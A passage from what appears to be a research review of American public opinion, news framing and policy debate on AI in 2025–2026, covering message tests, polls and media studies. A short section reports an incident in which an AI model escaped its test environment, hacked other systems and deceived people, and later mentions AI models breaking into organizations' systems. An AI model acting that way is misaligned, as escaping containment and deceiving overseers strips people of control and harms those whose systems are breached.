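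An earlier date generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, and it did not raise support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecasts, they found that reading any of them increased concern about unemployment but did not change views on policy.

UC Merced's news story about the study, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later reports that only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about job loss. The summary of the published paper fits the later passage better. Menon and Zhang thought the distant date might have seemed more credible. That is plausible, since believing the earliest forecast in March 2024 meant imagining AI replacing teachers and nurses within about two years. But the result doesn't prove that distant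 warnings work better, because the difference between a clear effect for one date and an unclear effect for another could be due to chance.

The experiment was about jobs, so it can't establish how people would respond to a predicted date for losing control of AI. But it is evidence against the assumption, common in advocacy and journalism, that people will demand action once they learn how little time is left. A nearer date may make people feel the threat is closer but also make them less likely to believe the forecaster.

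Research on climate news has produced similar results. In *Upping the ante?* (2021), Feldman and Hart showed 2,333 participants news posts that used the term "climate change," "climate crisis" or "climate emergency." The posts appeared to come from the Associated Press, and each had a headline, a picture and the start of a story about the effects of climate change, action against it, or both.

Stronger terms for climate change, such as "emergency," did not change readers' fear, hope, support for policy, intentions to act, or belief that people could do something together, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021). Readers found news that used "emergency" slightly less credible and newsworthy. Feldman told Grist that the researchers were "pretty surprised" by how little the terms mattered. The content of the stories mattered more. The New Statesman (2021) reported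 that news about the effects of climate change raised fear and lowered people's belief that action could work, compared with news about action. Fear-appeal theory would predict this pattern.

The climate experiment is a limited guide to AI. As *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* points out, "emergency" suggests danger as well as immediacy, so the wording changed severity and urgency together. Climate change was also an old issue, and many Americans had already made up their minds about it, while Zaller's theory predicts that opinion moves more easily on a new issue. And a word that has no effect in one post might still have a good or bad effect after years of repetition.

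No published experiment seems to have varied only the prescriptive language in news about AI. The closest American research is FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). FrameWorks, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested messages on 7,867 adults in three survey experiments. Although the report is dated 2026, the surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, starting before ChatGPT came out. The messages were mainly about bias and harm to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and included nothing about extinction.

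Two of the messages were almost identical except for who had to act. One read "we need to advocate for AI regulations," and the other read "the government must implement AI regulations." A third message criticized companies for putting profit first and ended, "We must act now to fix this." A fourth repeated most of that criticism but ended instead with a description of a better future and the rules that would produce it. FrameWorks also measured whether people believed that government, corporations or society as a whole could reduce bias in AI, which is the decisive belief in fear-appeal theory.

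These messages could almost support a proper test of prescription. But FrameWorks compared each message with a control group that read nothing, so an effect could come from the criticism, the remedy or both. Measuring what "must" adds would require comparing the messages with each other. Even then, the effect of the instruction would be hard to separate from that of the deadline, because the message that ended with "We must act now" contained both.

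A British field experiment had the same problem, although it measured behavior rather than survey answers. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes how Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to advertise local talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users. Some users saw an urgent instruction and others a polite invitation. The instruction got more engagement, even though earlier focus groups had preferred the invitation.

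An instruction to attend a nearby talk is easy to follow, and most people who respond to an Extinction Rebellion advertisement are probably sympathetic already, so this result doesn't show that "Congress must act" would persuade a skeptical reader of Politico. People in the focus groups were poor judges of which message would move them. This matters more widely because some of the most quoted research on AI warnings relies on asking people to make that judgment.

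### Why do extinction warnings do badly?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey designed to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public engagement with AI risk, and its partners surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and the weakest of four messages each time.

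The theme of jobs ranked first, the theme of children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages because it forces people to choose instead of calling everything important. But some theme always has to rank last, and without a control group the test can't show whether the existential messages left people unmoved, put them off, or persuaded them a little less than the others did. Each theme also had only three messages, and one about an AI therapist who made a user doubt reality lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. In Seismic's own focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

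Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger protection against catastrophic AI, and they argue that campaigners should build support for it by talking about jobs and children. Their stake in the answer does not invalidate the ranking, and a campaign has good reason to want accurate results. But it is a reason for caution when the paper goes from finding that existential risk came last to claiming that a movement built on it would be difficult or even counterproductive.

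Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, got a similar result by a different method. It tested 11 arguments about AI's harms in a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), an article from the lab's side, reports that environmental damage increased people's willingness to act the most and extinction increased it the least. Job loss ranked much lower than it had in Seismic's test. Seismic had no environmental theme, so the top result depended partly on which arguments were tested. Extinction came last in both tests, and this is more persuasive than either result alone because the tests were so different.

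The lab also had interests relevant to its findings. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use. To its credit, it then reported that their central concern did worst. But the proposal also lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders. That fund supports campaigns against data centers, and the Waging Nonviolence article uses the environmental result to ask for more money for such campaigns.

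Anger, not fear, was the emotion most closely associated with willingness to act. People may find it easier to be angry about a data center because a particular company wants to build it and a particular council has to approve it. A resident who is upset about her water supply can attend the council meeting, but she has no similar meeting to attend when she reads that some future AI system might kill everyone.

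Researchers have at least three explanations for why warnings about extinction work so badly, and each suggests a different fix. Trippenbach and colleagues emphasize terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to what they already believe. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. If they are right, campaigners should talk about something other than extinction. Fear-appeal theory suggests that the warnings lack a believable remedy, so campaigners should keep talking about extinction but add one. The third explanation is that people just don't believe the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's results fit this explanation best, since their participants considered existential harm less likely than other harms but no less important if it happened. In that case, offering evidence of the risk would help more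 than offering comfort.

Concrete stories do seem to make readers more concerned about AI risk. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI risk. Every story raised concern, and stories about individual victims raised it more than those with statistics. A writer can tell this kind of story about a teenager harmed by a chatbot, but it is harder to do for extinction, which hasn't happened, and until recently no AI system had done anything that looked much like the start of it.

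That changed in the summer of 2026, after Seismic's test. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that Engagious, an opinion research firm, held with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and in August. In the first round, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as grounds for concern about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. It became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models online. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident.

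Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophe, which people had dismissed as conjecture in July, now seemed plausible. The evidence and the messenger had changed, though the warning was about as severe as before. The new script no longer relied on conservatives trusting the people selling the product.

Focus groups are too small and too easily influenced by the moderator to measure how many Americans would respond this way. The new script also differed from the old one by admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood and dropping a weak argument about AI making people dumber. Engagious was testing a case for safety rules, so it had reason to be pleased with a script that worked. Still, this is the only one of these message tests that followed a real incident, and it suggests that the poor results of 2025 may not be permanent.

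Participants already supported six specific policies before they heard about the incident, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a switch to turn a system off in a crisis. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would face no limits if America restrained itself, and most of them favored a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly.

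## How far apart are Washington and the public on AI?

Congress or a federal agency would have to adopt most of the safety measures that Engagious's focus groups liked, so it matters whether the people who work there see AI the way voters do. Complaints about a gulf between Washington and the public usually mix what people expect of AI, what they want the government to do about it, and how much they care. There is good evidence of a wide gap in expectations between the public and people who build or study AI, but few of those people work in Washington. The gap on policy seems much narrower.

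### What people expect of AI

The most quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
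| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The experts were much more hopeful overall, but they worried about false information and bias as much as the public did. They were also more pessimistic about one occupation, truck driving, where 62 percent of them expected fewer jobs, compared with 33 percent of the public. Some of the overall gap reflects uncertainty rather than pessimism, since a third of the public was unsure whether AI would help or harm them personally.

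The gender makeup of the expert sample explains only a little of the difference. Among the experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected a positive effect on the country. Those percentages imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been near 50 percent, still almost three times the public's.

These AI experts are authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, not Washington insiders. Too few government employees responded for Pew to report their views separately. The usual terms make the two groups easy to confuse. For example, Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, describes a "night and day" gap between the public and "AI insiders," whom a hurried reader could take for lobbyists.

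*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the public with another group of insiders, the staff of Anthropic. In August 2026, the company put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its employees, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed about how much it would advance. Ninety-one percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. More than half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

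Sacher and colleagues also fed people's answers into an economic model. The median American's answers implied growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. Even the lower figure is about double the growth Americans are used to, so the public seems to expect AI to have a substantial effect on the economy.

Pew measured whether people thought AI would be good for the country, while Anthropic mostly measured how capable they thought it would become. People can expect AI to become very capable and still dread it. In both of Anthropic's groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. If the public came to share the staff's view of AI's future abilities, it might therefore worry more about jobs. This gives some reason to doubt Maria Curi's advice in Axios that AI executives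 should do a better job of selling the technology's benefits.

Anthropic's employees may be better forecasters than most people because they work with the technology every day. But many of them stand to gain if the company succeeds, and someone who doubts that AI will improve much is unlikely to apply for a job there.

Americans who use AI more tend to be more hopeful about it. In the summer of 2026, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country over ten years, and the same share expected it to be bad, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9 percent expected good and 54 percent expected bad. Most of the federal policymakers in Penta's survey used AI daily, so they may be more hopeful than their constituents, but this is a guess. People who already like AI probably use it more,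 and the Penta results that Axios published covered officials' use of AI, not their expectations of it.

### Where the gap on policy closes

Pew's experts and the public largely agreed about regulation. About six in ten adults and 56 percent of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Sixty-two percent of adults and 53 percent of experts also doubted that the government would regulate it well. The experts were more divided about companies. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

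People can be hopeful about AI and still want more rules for it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that, in a survey that spring, 43 percent of the people who expected a "very positive" effect said the government had done too little. That group had only 84 members, but the experts' answers support the same conclusion.

There is much less evidence on people who work in Washington. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, an article for congressional staff, reports a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 57 percent of aides supported a mix of federal and state AI rules. Another 37 percent wanted federal rules only, which was the Trump administration's position. Support for a mix was almost identical in the two parties, at 57.5 percent of Republican aides and 57 percent of Democratic ones. If these figures are right, many Republican aides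 disagreed with Trump on preempting state rules.

The result is hard to trust because HillFaith gives no sample size. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), a February notice that puts the total number of aides at about 12,000, doesn't give one either. If a random sample of 100 aides had answered, the margin of error on the 57 percent would be about 10 points, so actual support could be below half. HillFaith's figure of 77 percent for Republican women could be based on only a few people. The wording also favored the option by describing it as a "reasonable" combination of federal and state rules.

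Annenberg asked the public about the same subject in its spring survey, and the answers look quite different. Fifty-two percent wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI, 15 percent preferred the states, and 33 percent weren't sure. But Annenberg did not offer a mix of the two as an answer, and someone who wants Washington to lead may be happy for states to keep their own laws. The two surveys therefore can't show whether aides and voters disagree about preemption.

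Washington outlets sometimes make it unclear whose opinion they are reporting. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* attributes that view to "most lawmakers," but the evidence is a survey of senior congressional staff. A chief of staff may well know what her boss thinks, but the headline would be more accurate if it said "staffers."

Older surveys of local officials by Hatz and colleagues show that Republican interest in regulation predates the current fight over preemption, but they are a poor guide to Congress in 2026.

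None of these surveys put the same questions about AI policy to both Washington insiders and the public. A pollster could easily do this by giving Annenberg's questions, word for word, to a group like Penta's. Until someone publishes such a comparison, no precise figure for the gap between Washington and the public is credible.

### What the public wanted in 2026

The public's views are better documented. Annenberg asked whether the government had done "too little," "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent chose "too little" in the summer, up from 65 percent in the spring, and 8 percent chose "too much" both times.

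Majorities in both parties wanted more regulation, but Democrats were more likely to want it. In the summer, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans chose "too little." The spring survey found much larger party gaps on a different question, whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. Those gaps ranged from 65 to 79 points, with the smallest on AI regulation.

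In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77 percent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). When asked what regulation should put first, 80 percent chose protecting the public interest and 19 percent promoting innovation. The parties were only six points apart, with 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans choosing the public interest.

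The party gap is probably smaller in Fox's poll because "the public interest" is easy to support and doesn't involve blaming anyone. Annenberg's question invited people to criticize the government, which Republicans controlled. The parties did divide when Fox asked whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries, with about six in ten Democrats in favor and about six in ten Republicans wanting the country to act alone.

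Voters also see a gap between themselves and Washington. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents said neither the Trump administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). It is less clear whom they want in charge. Axios's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge over Democrats on handling AI.

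The share of Americans who say AI is harmful depends heavily on whether they can choose a middle answer. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Annenberg's survey let people say that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 35 percent did, which left 39 percent expecting a negative effect and 18 percent a positive one. Only the ABC poll shows a majority who think AI is bad, but among people who took a side, the negative share was larger in Annenberg's survey, at about two-thirds.

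A pollster can even change what a result seems to mean after the interviews, by relabeling the question. In its first report on the spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center said one question was about AI's effect on "relations between the United States and China." Five percent expected a good effect and 43 percent a bad one. The August report labeled the same results "U.S. competition with China." Someone who saw only the later label would conclude that Americans expect AI to hurt their country's chances against China, which is a different and more surprising claim.

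### Too fast, or should slow down?

Hendrix's comparison of five national polls from 2026 is the clearest example of how question wording changes poll results. The share of people unhappy with AI's pace ranged from 55 to 77 percent.

| Poll | What people chose between | Too fast, or slow down | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, Sept. 24–27 | Companies should stop or slow "powerful" AI until someone can evaluate its safety, keep the current pace, or move faster | 77% | Not published | Not published |
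| Economist/YouGov, Oct. 2–5 | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, Sept. 24–28 | AI in the United States is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News, Jan. 23–26 | The use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, Sept. 16–18 | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 55% | 68% | 41% |

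Polls by Quinnipiac and CBS, taken about a week apart, both asked what companies should do, but their results differed by 22 points. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12 percent in CBS's. Unlike CBS's question, Quinnipiac's gave a reason to stop (the systems' safety was in doubt) and a point at which companies could start again. In Entman's terms, Quinnipiac's question was itself a short frame because it included a problem and a remedy. Differences in how the two pollsters found and interviewed people may also explain some of the gap.

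YouGov conducted two of the polls less than three weeks apart, and their results differed by 16 points. The Economist's question was whether AI was advancing too quickly, while CBS's was what companies should do. A person can think AI is advancing too quickly and still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps because of China. This may be especially common among Republicans, since 59 percent said the pace was too quick but only 41 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop.

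Offering "not sure" as an answer made less difference. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that included this option, and 16 percent chose it. Still, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, about the same as in AP-NORC's poll. The "not sure" answers seem to have come mostly from people who would otherwise have called the pace about right.

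Democrats and Republicans appear to have moved further apart during the year on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought it was. By October the gap had grown from five points to 23, though the October poll covered only registered voters. Most Republicans still said the pace was too quick. Democratic candidates had attacked Trump for resisting regulation, and in September he had rejected calls for a slowdown. Cue theory predicts that voters will divide after party leaders do, so the wider gap is some evidence that voters had begun to follow their leaders.

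None of the five pollsters campaigns on AI, but some other widely quoted surveys come from groups that do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants much stricter control of advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in its development until it is proven safe. Only 30 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop development, probably in part because they could choose to slow it down instead. But polls from campaigning groups do not always give the most alarming number. A survey for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who ran for Congress and became a target of the AI industry, found that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, which is lower than any figure in Hendrix's comparison.

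### How much the issue matters to voters

The same survey for Bores's group found that AI came last among 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). This result is more believable because the group was founded to make AI a political issue and had no reason to want it. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's October survey. AP-NORC also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

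The 77 percent in Fox's poll who called AI regulation urgent did not have to rank it against other issues, so their answer can be consistent with AI's low place in the rankings. A voter can sincerely call AI rules urgent and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Together, the results show that a politician who backs regulation will annoy few people, but that few voters will vote against one who does nothing.

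Congressional staff appear to understand that few voters rank AI among their top issues. Punchbowl News and the firm LSG regularly survey chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other senior aides. The April edition, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), asked which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Ninety-three percent of aides named inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent named AI or data centers. One row of the published table looks like a misprint, because the overall figure for crime is higher than the figure for either party. Still, the low result for AI fits the voter polls.

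This is the closest thing here to a comparison of insiders with the public, but it covers only what insiders think voters care about. An aide who left AI off her list of three might still be very worried about it herself. She might also have answered differently by November, after AI models broke into other organizations' systems over the summer.

Only 11 percent of aides surveyed by Punchbowl News thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended, while 43 percent thought it was likely to pass protections for children online. So the widest gap on policy may be between what voters say they want and what aides expect Congress to do. Aides who want new rules, as the public does, could still have good reason to spend their time on bills that might pass.

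A low ranking for "AI" probably understates how much the technology matters to voters, because some of its effects fall under other issues. A voter who blames a data center for her electricity bill may tell a pollster that her main issue is the cost of living. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38 percent expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, and 41 percent of workers were at least somewhat worried about losing work or hours to it. By the summer, 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area.

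Although AI ranks low, most people seem to have a general attitude toward it that lasts longer than a single interview. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, about four months apart, and their answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of .64 between the two. Opinions about AI may still be less firm than opinions about abortion.

### What coverage stresses and what people worry about

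If Washington's priorities shaped the news, coverage might stress different dangers from the ones that worry readers. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), from CARMA, a company that sells media analysis, compares news coverage with public concerns for the first half of 2026. It draws on 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets and a survey in 19 markets.

| Risk | Share of risk coverage | Share of people who call it serious |
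|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 20% | 45% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 19% | 46% |
| Cybercrime and fraud | 18% | 51% |
| Lost privacy or more surveillance | 15% | 43% |
| AI beyond human oversight | 13% | 40% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% | 36% |
| Bias and discrimination | 5% | 20% |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | 1% | 22% |

Only the order of the risks can be compared, because people could choose as many risks as they liked, while the coverage figures are shares of a total. The same three risks lead both lists, and the next three are in the same order. This suggests that journalists and the public worry about much the same things.

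The CARMA study is weak evidence about the United States. Only 400 of the people surveyed were Americans, and Sanchis does not list their worries separately. The reported total of 6,300 respondents is 300 more than the sum of the country samples. Trust was the most common emotion people felt about AI worldwide, which clearly differs from American opinion. CARMA's clients are communications departments, and the study ends with advice for them.

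Sanchis also reports a gap between the coverage and the public on responsibility, but it is weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears. Governments and regulators had the largest share of responsibility in the coverage, at 35 percent, but only 10 percent of the public chose them. The survey question was about who should be most responsible when an AI system causes harm, while the coverage figure seems to measure who is responsible for AI's future more generally. People can blame a company for a faulty product and still want the government to regulate it. In Fox's poll, just over half of voters gave a great deal of responsibility to each.

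A rougher comparison, using American sources, shows a difference that CARMA's list could not. Privacy and security ranked second to last among the harms that Allaham and colleagues counted in American news, yet privacy had the worst result of the 13 areas in Annenberg's surveys, with 69 percent expecting AI to have a bad effect on it. The category that ranked last in the news included overreliance on AI, but dependence on AI for thinking was the second most common fear in Anthropic's late 2025 poll of nearly 52,000 Americans (Anthropic, 2026). Fifty-six percent feared it, compared with 64 percent who feared job losses.

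Pew's surveys also found that many people feared AI would erode basic human abilities, so the evidence for this fear doesn't come only from an AI company, which is not a neutral pollster. The news stories end in October 2024, before the polls, and coverage of dependence on chatbots may have grown since then. Reporters in Washington might also neglect this fear because a student's gradual loss of the ability to write without help is harder to report than a layoff, which has a date and a company that announced it, or a fraud, which has a victim who can describe what happened.

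## Does coverage lead public opinion and policy, or follow them?

The risks that get the most news coverage also tend to be the ones the public worries about most. The coverage may have caused those worries or followed them. Reporters and the public may also have been reacting to the same frauds and layoffs.

Experiments show that an article can change opinion, but they don't show how much of today's opinion came from articles. Participants read what researchers assign them, while people at home choose their own news. Someone who dislikes technology companies may prefer outlets that criticize them, so her opinions influence what she reads as well as the other way around. Readers also see competing messages. In September 2026, they could see Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace on Saturday and Trump's dismissal of it on Sunday. And news coverage usually starts with an event. When an AI model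 breaks into a company's computers, some of the readers who worry would have worried however the story was framed.

### How events, elites and coverage could be connected

Each possible path from an event or a speech to a law predicts a different order of changes.

| Path | What should change first | Whose opinions should change most |
|---|---|---|
| Elites influence coverage, which influences opinion and then policy | Politicians' and executives' statements | Attentive supporters of those politicians |
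| Coverage influences opinion, which influences policy | The amount or framing of coverage | People who follow the news |
| Events influence coverage and opinion separately | The event | People who hear of the event, whichever outlet they use |
| Experience influences opinion without coverage | AI's effects on particular people | Workers who lose hours to AI, or residents near a planned data center |
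| Opinion influences elites, who influence coverage | Opinion | People who were worried before politicians spoke |
| Elites make policy without the public | Lobbying and official decisions | Hardly anyone's at first |

Influence can run in several directions at once. A politician may notice that voters are worried and give a speech about it, which then increases worry among the voters who trust her.

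Coverage can also influence people both by telling them about an event and by framing it. Hardly anyone sees an AI model break into a computer system, so most people can react only after someone reports it. Critics of Washington coverage make the stronger claim that the framing of such reports determines what people conclude. If readers of very different outlets all became equally worried, the facts reported would be a more likely cause than the framing.

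### Who moves first, Congress or the public?

Schiff tried to answer this with messages from 2017 to 2019. The data included 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Schiff used keywords to identify the innovation, ethics and competition frames and counted each group's messages by week.

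The table shows how much one group's count rose in weeks when another group's count was one standard deviation higher than usual. "Unclear" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Groups compared | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, when the public's count was high | +22% | +20% | +13%, unclear | +4%, unclear |
| Public, when Congress's count was high | +2% | +2% | +3%, unclear | +1%, unclear |
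| Congress, when the Times's count was high | +13% | +18% | +14%, unclear | +4%, unclear |
| Times, when Congress's count was high | +8% | +9% | +6%, unclear | +1%, unclear |
| Public, when the Times's count was high | 0%, unclear | 0%, unclear | +2%, unclear | -1%, unclear |
| Times, when the public's count was high | +1%, unclear | +7%, unclear | +3%, unclear | -2%, unclear |

Schiff concluded that the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The gap between 22 percent and 2 percent is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both figures reflect the same tendency of the two tweet counts to rise in the same weeks. Congress posted only a handful of tweets about AI each week, so its count could easily double, while a similar percentage change in the public's roughly 31,000 would take thousands more tweets. The correlation was about equally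 significant in both directions (p = .003 and .002).

Schiff's other model is better evidence of which group moved first because it followed all three groups over later weeks. Congress tweeted more after a jump in public tweeting, but the public did not tweet more after a jump in Congress's tweets. Public attention explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention. But this kind of model requires a choice about which group to credit for changes within the same week, and that choice can affect the result. Schiff also warned that the models leave out outside events. A product launch could prompt the public to tweet one week and a senator the next, even if the senator never noticed the public's tweets.

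The "public" here is also unusual because it consists of people who used the hashtag #AI in 2018, probably including many enthusiasts and people promoting products. About 19 percent of their tweets used the innovation frame and 5 percent the ethics frame, so Congress had little public discussion of ethics to follow.

Attention to AI in the Times and in Congress tended to rise and fall together, as it would if reporters and politicians responded to each other. The newspaper's articles had no clear link to public tweeting. The results for separate frames are less useful because 5,170 of the 5,773 articles contained an innovation keyword, so the count of innovation articles was almost the same as the count of all AI articles.

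Congress seems to have taken up some subjects without following the public. Over the three years, the share of its AI tweets about ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the public's share grew only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Competition grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of Congress's AI tweets, with no clear link to the public or the Times. Schiff suggests that members may have been listening to military and geopolitical experts. On the race with China, at least, elites may have taken up the subject before the public or the Times did.

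### Do people who follow the news change their minds?

Researchers can better estimate how news affects individuals by interviewing the same people twice. Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and interviewed 1,205 of them again that fall, measuring support for AI on an index from 0 to 4. After adjusting for earlier support, party, education and other characteristics, people who followed technology news almost every day scored about 0.30 points higher in the fall than those who rarely followed it, a difference equal to 7.5 percent of the index's range.

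Coverage in those months leaned positive, with the social progress frame appearing in 55 percent of it and the Pandora's box frame in 33 percent. Zaller's theory predicts that people who receive more messages will move toward the side they hear more often, so the result supports the claim that coverage leads opinion. People's answers in their own words fit the theory less well. When Brewer and colleagues asked in March what first came to mind about AI, 13 percent answered in the Pandora's box frame and 9 percent in the social progress frame.

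The panel data don't rule out the possibility that AI enthusiasts sought out the news. Brewer and colleagues measured news use only in the first survey, so they couldn't test whether supporters of AI later read more about it. They also measured support with just three questions, so two people with the same score in March may have started with different attitudes.

The link between news and support also disappeared among people who seldom watched science fiction or talked about technology. Films and conversations may strengthen the news's effect, as Brewer and colleagues suggest, or news may matter mainly to people who already enjoy the subject. In any case, a person who follows technology news may read reviews of new phones and never see an article about Congress.

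If frequent readers move toward the tone of what they read, they should have become more critical of AI as coverage did. Nobody seems to have repeated this panel since ChatGPT came out.

Media use looks less important in Li, Zheng and Xu's *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* (2025), a survey of 981 American adults. Trust was the strongest predictor of opinions about AI, followed by how people coped with the threats they saw in it, then media use, then knowledge. People who trusted AI companies and science were more positive about AI, as were those who used more social media or liberal news media. People with greater science literacy were more negative.

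Coverage could still have a large effect despite this ranking. Articles about safety failures might make readers distrust AI companies, and that distrust might make them dislike AI. In a survey that compares trust with media use, the whole effect could then appear to come from trust, even though the articles caused the distrust. Trust in AI companies is also so close to an opinion of AI that we should expect the two to be strongly related.

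### What people search for

Google searches show what people are curious about without a poll. Trippenbach and colleagues plotted searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and found that those for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained low even then. An international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November had little effect on these searches.

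Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when searches for "AI suicide" surged. News outlets were then widely covering the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents blamed ChatGPT. A smaller peak came in October 2024, after reports about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to a chatbot.

These two cases help separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the events themselves, because months passed between each death and the national coverage of it. Setzer died in February 2024 and Raine in April 2025, but searches rose only when their parents' lawsuits made the deaths national news. This is good evidence of agenda setting, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about regulation, or that readers were responding to how the story was framed rather than to the death of a child.

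The flat line for "AI regulation" also doesn't necessarily mean that few people searched for it. Google Trends scales each chart to its highest point instead of giving the number of searches, so a large number can look tiny beside a much larger peak. The data are worldwide, and Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search patterns are volatile and sensitive to bursts of news.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

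Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill originally included a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision.

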